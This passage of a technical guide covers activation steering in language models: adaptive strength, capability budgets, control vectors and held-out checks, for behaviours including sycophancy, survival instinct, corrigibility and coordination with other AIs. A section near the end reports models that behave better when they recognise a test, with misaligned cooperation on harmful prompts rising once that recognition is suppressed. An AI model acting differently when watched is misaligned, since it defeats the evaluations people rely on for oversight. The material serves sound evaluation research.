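| h | Unsteered probability | KL limit | In-Distribution Steering | Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.12 | 0.54 → 0.29 | 2.5 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 0.49 |
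| (3, 3) | 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.72 | 1.5 → 0.95 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
| (5, 3) | 0.88 | 1.50 → 0.99 | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.02 → 0.88 |

A KL limit restricts how much steering changes the output but does not detect whether steering is needed. Here it gives the largest coefficient to the third token, which needs steering least. "Now" is already likely there, so making it nearly certain changes the probabilities very little. At a limit of 0.13, the rule would allow any coefficient on that token.

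In-Distribution Steering applies the strongest permitted push, so it moves every activation to the far edge of the normal range, even one that is already typical of the behaviour.

### Results with adaptive strength

Vogels and colleagues compared In-Distribution Steering, an adaptive method, with fixed coefficients (α) of 1 and 1.5 on three free-text datasets in six models. They scored each method by the net share of failing replies that steering corrected, which is negative if steering makes results worse. The average score across models was 0.55 for the adaptive method, 0.32 for α = 1 and 0.27 for α = 1.5. The adaptive method's text had slightly higher perplexity, at 4.7, compared with 4.3 for α = 1 and 4.6 for α = 1.5.

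The adaptive method may have performed better partly because it steered more strongly. In Gemma 2 2B, its average coefficient over layers and tokens was 0.33 on questions about immediate rewards and 0.21 on hallucination, compared with 0.08 for the method with α = 1. On the refusal dataset, where α = 1 already worked well, the two methods scored 0.86 and 0.84 on average across models, and the fixed coefficient gave lower perplexity. A sweep over fixed coefficients and layers would have been a stronger comparison.

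Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the strength of the methods they compared. They trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, then chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5 percent and lowering the MMLU score by no more than 3 percent. The table gives the toxicity of the models' replies, in percent.

| Model | No steering | Difference in means, fixed strength | Difference in means, scaled for each token |
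|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

This is better evidence for adapting the strength, since both versions had the same capability budget. The benefit comes largely from steering unrelated text less. Wikipedia sentences and MMLU questions rarely look toxic, so the classifiers weaken the steering on them, which allows a larger λ for toxic prompts.

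The budget is a poor guide to the quality of steered replies. In a demonstration of steering away from bananas, a model steered with the scaled difference-in-means vector avoided the fruit, but turned a story about a hungry monkey into text about numbered files. On an unrelated story, the model continued sensibly with the scaled vector but switched to computer code with the fixed one.

### Whether adapting is worth the extra parts

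Each adaptive method introduces several new choices, either in place of the original one or in addition to it. In-Distribution Steering has settings for the compression, the boundary and the minimum quality of a layer. Vogels and colleagues used the same three values in every experiment, although their later tests showed that performance depended on them. W2S-Multi has a ranking network, an answer classifier and six constants for deciding when to stop. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering keeps the overall strength λ and adds a classifier at each layer and a minimum accuracy for using that layer. Its developers set this minimum to 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for bananas.

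These parts can overfit just as a layer and coefficient can. A predictor trained on multiple-choice questions may learn which prompts favour "Yes", and a toxicity classifier may learn to recognise offensive words but miss polite threats. The data used to train and tune them therefore has to stay separate from the test set.

The evidence is also weakest for free text, the output that matters most. The experiments on choosing layers mainly measured the probabilities of supplied answers, and Hundia and colleagues could not reliably predict from activation geometry which inputs would respond to steering in free text. There is some free-text evidence for adaptive strength, but mostly for behaviours such as toxicity and refusal.

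A classifier that turns steering on only for inputs that need it is the most useful addition when most inputs need no steering, as when reducing toxicity. It is much less useful when every reply should show the behaviour, such as a formal tone. If a fixed setting reverses the effect on many inputs, adjusting a positive coefficient cannot correct them, and it is better to try predicting the layer for each input or using a different vector. An adaptive method's extra parts are worth maintaining only if the method beats a fixed setting with a tuned coefficient.

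## Checking a chosen setting on held-out behaviour

A sweep shows only that a setting scored well on the examples and metric used to select it. Checking whether it works more widely requires further tests after the choice is final. Raj ran such tests on four chat models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems.

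### Selecting under a capability budget

Raj split each behaviour's questions into a set for building vectors, a validation set and a test set, and used the same split for every model. Sycophancy had 900, 300 and 300 questions in these sets, and corrigibility, the smallest dataset, had 204, 68 and 68. Three benchmarks measured capability: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). Each had about 1,500 items for selection and another 1,172 to 1,500 for the final check.

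The choice of layer depended only on behaviour. Of the nine layers in the window described earlier, the chosen layer had the largest combined effect, measured as the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer under positive steering plus the largest decrease under negative steering.

Raj used capability only to choose the coefficient. For each value from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, Raj measured the change in accuracy on each benchmark and took the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval. The rule allowed a coefficient only if this lower end stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. The budgets were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj then chose the allowed coefficient with the largest behavioural gain. The rule always allowed α = 0, so the result could be no steering.

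In this invented example, the last column gives the lowest of the three lower ends.

| α | Gain in behaviour | Worst lower end (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −5.4 |

A budget of 1 point selects α = 0.5, and budgets of 3 and 5 both select α = 1.5.

Because this search fixes the layer before checking capability, it would miss a layer with a slightly weaker effect that does less damage and so allows a larger coefficient.

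Raj fixed the chosen setting and ran it on the test questions and the remaining benchmark items. A setting passed if the confidence interval for its gain lay above zero and its accuracy stayed within the same budget on every benchmark. Raj did not try another setting after a failure. If a bad setting has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, trying up to five bad settings until one passes raises the chance of a false pass to 41 percent, assuming independent errors.

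### What survived the freeze

Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget | Combinations where the rule chose to steer | Survived both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Over the 109 distinct steered settings, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on validation questions and 0.124 on test questions. A setting's two gains differed by 0.019 on average. Overfitting to the validation questions was therefore minor here, although the 109 settings are not independent, since many share a model and a behaviour.

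Settings failed more often on capability than on behaviour. With a 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 stayed within the budget on new benchmark items. With a 3-point budget, 15 settings failed: 8 on capability alone, 4 on behaviour alone and 3 on both. Four of Mistral's five settings passed both checks at 1 point, and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral had the lowest pass rate, with 8 of 14 settings, and Qwen had the highest, with 12 of 14.

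### Why a budget of one point is hard to certify

A harmless setting can easily fail a 1-point budget. Suppose steering changes the correctness of a share q of the answers on a benchmark with n items, and that as many change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. There is no true loss, but the measured change still varies by chance, with a 95 percent margin of

1.96 · √(q/n)

For q = 0.05 and n = 1,500, this is 0.0113, or about 1.1 points. If the measured change is zero, the lower end of the interval is about −1.1 points and the setting fails. To pass, the steered model has to score at least 0.13 points better than the unsteered one, which happens by luck about 41 percent of the time. With three such benchmarks and independent errors, a harmless setting passes all three only about 7 percent of the time.

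The next table extends this calculation to other losses and budgets, with the same three benchmarks of 1,500 items.

| True loss on each benchmark | Chance of passing at 1 point | At 3 points | At 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 point | under 0.1% | 81% | over 99% |
| 3 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 81% |

Under these assumptions, a setting is likely to pass only if the budget exceeds its true loss by about 2 points. Reducing the margin to 0.5 points would give a harmless setting a 97.5 percent chance of passing one benchmark with a 1-point budget, but it would take about 7,700 items, or about 3,100 if steering changed only 2 percent of the answers.

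The same noise affects selection. A coefficient that only just passes on the selection items has often passed by luck, which is unlikely to repeat on the holdout. This may explain much of the low survival at 1 point. Raj also warns that the low survival may reflect conservative confidence bounds as well as real damage. A failed check therefore means that the experiment did not establish a loss below 1 point, not that it showed a larger one.

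### Abilities outside the budget

The settings chosen at 3 points then went through tests that were not used to select them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval entirely below zero, so most of the individual results were inconclusive. Each condition used the same 64 problems. If steering changes the correctness of a fifth of the answers, the formula above gives a margin of 11 points for one condition.

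Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.6 percent on average, and it rose more at higher relative strengths (a rank correlation of 0.82).

A capability budget therefore covers only the abilities it measures. All three protected benchmarks are multiple-choice. GSM8K requires a long chain of correct steps, and steering affects every token in that chain, which may be why the losses were larger. A model that has to write code or solve problems needs a budget that includes such tasks.

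### New domains and free text

To test whether steering transfers between domains, Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and used them on political questions, and the reverse. Steering moved the answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 conditions, and in 9 of those the confidence interval excluded zero. Among the nine conditions with a clear gain in the original domain, a median of 46.5 percent of the gain carried over.

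The results behind that median vary widely. In Llama 3.1, negative steering with the political vector lowered sycophancy by 0.032 on political questions and by 0.085 on research questions. In Mistral, negative steering with the research vector lowered it by 0.037 on research questions but raised it by 0.026 on political ones. The test was also easier than one on an entirely new domain, because only the vectors were new to the target domain, while the layer and coefficient came from validation questions in both domains.

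Hallucination settings carried over well to TruthfulQA in a two-choice format, where 7 of 8 conditions moved in the intended direction, but not to free text. For the free-text test, Raj had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated each reply from 0 to 4 without seeing the model's name or the steering condition.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
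|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed in the right order. Refusal could be lowered but not raised, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination.

These ratings leave out some of the worst failures. In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 replies under negative refusal steering and 5 of 24 under positive hallucination steering had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded the prompts that led to these replies before judging and reported the counts separately, but anyone deploying the setting would have to count these replies as failures.

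A larger mismatch appears in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), where Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at five neighbouring layers. To choose the layers, they steered the model while it read a transcript, then asked it whether the assistant in the transcript had shown the behaviour. They picked the five layers with the largest total shift toward "yes".

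This metric could miss or overstate a change in the model's behaviour. On arithmetic questions with α = 1, the difference-in-means vector for sycophancy shifted the model's answer toward "no" by nearly as much as the usual gap between sycophantic and candid transcripts. Yet a judge rated the model's own replies 9.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with about 1 without steering. For deception in roleplay scenarios, steering shifted the answer toward "yes" but changed the judged replies by at most 1.3 points.

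The sycophantic replies were also less coherent, with a rating of 4.2, down from 9.2 at α = 0.5. The steering may have been too strong, because it added each layer's full difference in means at all five layers. Bajwa and Poesio averaged only 24 replies per condition, and neither they nor Raj checked their judge against human ratings. The other main limits of Raj's study are that it tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a single steering method.

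### What control vectors rule out

A gain on new questions still does not show that the steering vector's direction caused it, because adding almost any vector might have had the same effect. To test this, Raj replaced the steering vector at each of the 109 steered settings with control vectors of three kinds, 20 of each. The last column is calculated from the results for each model.

| Control | What it keeps the same | What a clear win over it rules out | Settings where the steering vector beat 97.5% of the controls |
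|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | Size of the push | Any push of this length would work | 96% |
| Vector from shuffled labels | Examples, method and length | The examples would work without the right labels | 72% |
| Random vector matched on KL divergence | Change in unrelated output | Any equally disruptive push would work | 84% |

A random vector of equal length is the weakest control because some directions disturb the output far more than others. The KL control scales each random vector so that it changes next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows with the square of the coefficient. If the steering vector causes a divergence of 0.04 and a random vector causes 0.01, doubling the random vector's coefficient matches them.

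Raj measured the divergence on 48 prompts from the other six behaviours and accepted a match within 10 percent. Overall, 95 percent of the vectors met this threshold, but only 82 percent did in Mistral.

The average gain was 0.124 for the steering vectors and close to zero for all three controls. These averages make the controls look weaker than they are because they combine settings meant to increase a behaviour with settings meant to reduce it. If a random push always lowers sycophancy a little, it counts as a loss in the first group and a gain in the second, and the two cancel. Comparing the controls separately for each direction avoids this problem.

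The share of settings that beat their controls is more informative, though 20 vectors are too few for a formal test at this threshold. This share was lowest for shuffled labels in Llama 3.1, at only 53 percent.

### How much of the direction shuffled labels preserve

To shuffle the labels, an experimenter flips a coin for each contrast pair and swaps its positive and negative examples if the coin lands heads. This is meant to preserve everything about the construction except the meaning of the labels. The resulting vector can still closely resemble the original.

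The three pairs from the first section have the differences (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), which average to (2, 0). There are eight ways to assign signs to these differences. Two give a vector in the original direction, two give one at 45 degrees to it, and the other four give the opposites of these. After rescaling to equal length, a quarter of the "shuffled" vectors are identical to the steering vector. The eight vectors average to zero, but each still points at least partly along the steering vector or its opposite.

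In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this problem at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using a vector meant to reduce sycophancy. They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds, including random vectors confined to the eight directions in which the activations vary most. They gave every vector a coefficient that produced a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts. With that coefficient, the steering vector shifted the score difference between the two answers by 4.23.

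| Control | 95th percentile of the shift | Vectors that beat the steering vector | Typical spread of the cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random within the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Four of the 320 shuffled vectors outperformed the steering vector, enough for it to fail the strict significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But all four were similar to the steering vector, with cosines above 0.8, and a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5 with it.

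They also derived an estimate of the spread that needs no steered runs. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and let u be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. Then the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

In the toy example, A is 2/2.16, or 0.93, and the exact value for the eight vectors is 0.87. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more data does not automatically reduce the resemblance. Across 21 combinations of Qwen-family model, dataset and layer, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

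Beating the shuffled vectors is therefore strong evidence that the labels matter, but a failure to do so is only weak evidence against that. Reporting the cosines with the result lets readers judge how strict the control was.

A steering vector that clearly beats random vectors may not be the only one that works. In the same experiment, vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the steering vector produced 73 percent of its effect, and random ones produced 27 percent on average. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue more generally that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. This matters for claims about how a model represents a concept, but someone who only wants a setting that works can accept any vector that passes the tests.

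A strict test also needs evidence that something can pass it, because otherwise a failure might mean only that the test was too strict. As a positive control, Luo and colleagues tested a vector for switching from English to French with the same kinds of control and a similar threshold. It passed in both models they tried.

### Steering toward the wrong behaviour

A vector can change the chosen score by producing an unintended behaviour. For example, a model steered against sycophancy might contradict every user instead of correcting only false claims. To tell these behaviours apart, Luo and colleagues put each of 64 facts in two prompts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right.

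They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is what an ordinary sycophancy test would measure. Performance also held up when the user was right in only one case, Qwen with complete answer choices. The other three results are consistent with a general tendency to disagree.

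Three human raters then read free-text replies, and the results reversed. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct replies to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without harming replies to users who were right. In Qwen, the increase was only 1.6 points and could have been due to chance. The replies were at most 64 tokens long, so they do not show how steering would affect longer answers.

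Luo and colleagues also used the human ratings to check an automatic judge, whose nearly 250,000 labels showed no other sign of a problem. The judge's agreement with the raters was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. They had required at least 0.80, so they treated its labels as exploratory.

### A tuning split that leaked

Kelkar and colleagues tried carefully to keep tuning separate from testing, but they made one mistake that is easy to repeat. They compared a difference-in-means vector for sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They took the layers from the library that supplied the role vectors, so they only had to tune the coefficient.

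They split 300 questions in half and kept both answer orders of each question in the same half. On the tuning half, they compared the log-odds of the sycophantic answer under steering with the average for ten random vectors at the same coefficient, and chose the coefficient with the largest difference in the expected direction. This is a better selection metric than the raw change because it subtracts the average effect of adding a random vector. They repeated the split with five random seeds, fixed the coefficient they chose most often, and tested it with three seeds.

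Within each seed, the tuning and test questions were separate. But the locked coefficient depended on all five tuning halves, and a test question under one seed could be a tuning question under another. In the three test sets, 19, 18 and 22 of the 150 questions overlapped in this way. Kelkar and colleagues disclosed the problem but did not measure its effect.

The effect is probably small, since the search covered only eight widely spaced coefficients. A single fixed split would have avoided it. The three test sets also overlap, because each contains 150 of the same 300 questions. A significant result in all three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent replications.

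Their results also show why a report needs more than one score. In Qwen 3 32B, the Skeptic and Judge vectors lowered the log-odds by similar amounts, 1.82 and 1.70, but Skeptic reduced the share of sycophantic answers by 18.1 points and Judge by only 4.4. The experiments included no general capability tests, so we don't know how the vectors affect the model's other abilities.

### Steering inside safety evaluations

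Developers also use steering to test their models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers suppress its internal signs of recognition and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments on honeypot scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave, and on longer audits. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the steering used directions from a sparse autoencoder.

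Anthropic (2026) repeated the approach for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing these representations led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", in particular cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The result is hard to interpret because the passage does not give the layer, the strength or the effect of control vectors. Some of the increase could come from steering itself, since *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, described earlier, showed that vectors unrelated to harmful requests can still raise the share of unsafe answers.

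Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried a similar method on GLM-5 and included control vectors built from unrelated contrasts. According to a secondhand summary by gentic.news, the control vectors changed behaviour as much as the vectors aimed at test recognition. If that is right, a rise in misbehaviour under steering does not by itself show that the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test.

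### A procedure from data split to report

The following procedure combines these checks. It assumes that someone has a behaviour in mind and contrast pairs for it.

1. Write down the claim before running anything. State the model, the behaviour, the direction of steering, the kind of prompts, the length of the replies and the smallest gain that would be useful. Set the capability budget and the coherence floor. Choose the number of benchmark items so that the expected margin is no more than about half the budget.

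2. Split the data once, and keep the split for every seed and model. Make separate sets for building the vector, validation and testing, and lock away a reserve set. Keep paraphrases and reordered versions of a question together. Divide each capability benchmark into selection and holdout items, and set aside prompts from at least one new domain that played no part in building the vector or choosing the setting.

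3. Check the judge. Have people label a few hundred replies, including some from very strong steering, where judges are most likely to go wrong. Decide in advance how much agreement is enough. If the judge falls short, revise its instructions and check it on newly labelled replies.

4. Choose the setting on validation data. Compare layers at equal relative strength, and include α = 0. Use forced-choice questions to discard layers and coefficients with no effect, then make the final choice from free text that meets the coherence floor and the capability budget. Leave some room below the budget, since a setting that only just passes will often fail on new items.

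5. Freeze everything that affects the output: the vector, layer, coefficient, token positions, prompt template and sampling settings. Save these with a date before opening the test set.

6. Run the behaviour test and the capability holdout once. Compare steered and unsteered answers to the same items, with confidence intervals. Record how many individual inputs moved the wrong way as well as the average.

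7. Test the frozen setting on free text of the length expected in use, on the new domain, and over several turns if the model will hold conversations. Count repetitive and unending replies as failures. Include mirrored cases in which the intended behaviour and its crude imitation call for different answers, such as users who are right and users who are wrong.

8. Test abilities outside the budget. At a minimum, include a task that needs a long written solution and a set of harmful requests. These tests can reveal new problems, but with few items they can't show that there are none.

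9. Run the controls at the frozen setting, separately for each direction of steering. Start with random vectors of equal length, then match them on KL divergence. Add vectors from shuffled labels if the claim is that the labels matter, and calculate their cosines with the steering vector. Use at least a few hundred vectors of each kind for a strict significance test. Twenty are enough for a rough comparison.

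10. If a required check fails, record the failure and stop using that test set to choose settings. When the interval is too wide to decide, the result is inconclusive, and a new test needs more items. When the loss or the missing effect is clear, go back to validation data and try a smaller coefficient, another layer or another vector. Then freeze the new setting and test it on the reserve set. If that fails too, leave the model unsteered or collect new test data.

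11. Publish the setting in a form that others can reproduce: the vector or the data behind it, how the layers are numbered, the token positions, the raw coefficient and the relative strength. Include the whole sweep, the number of settings tried, the data splits, the judge's instructions and its agreement with people. Report every result from the frozen setting, including failed checks, excluded replies and any conditions dropped after seeing the results.
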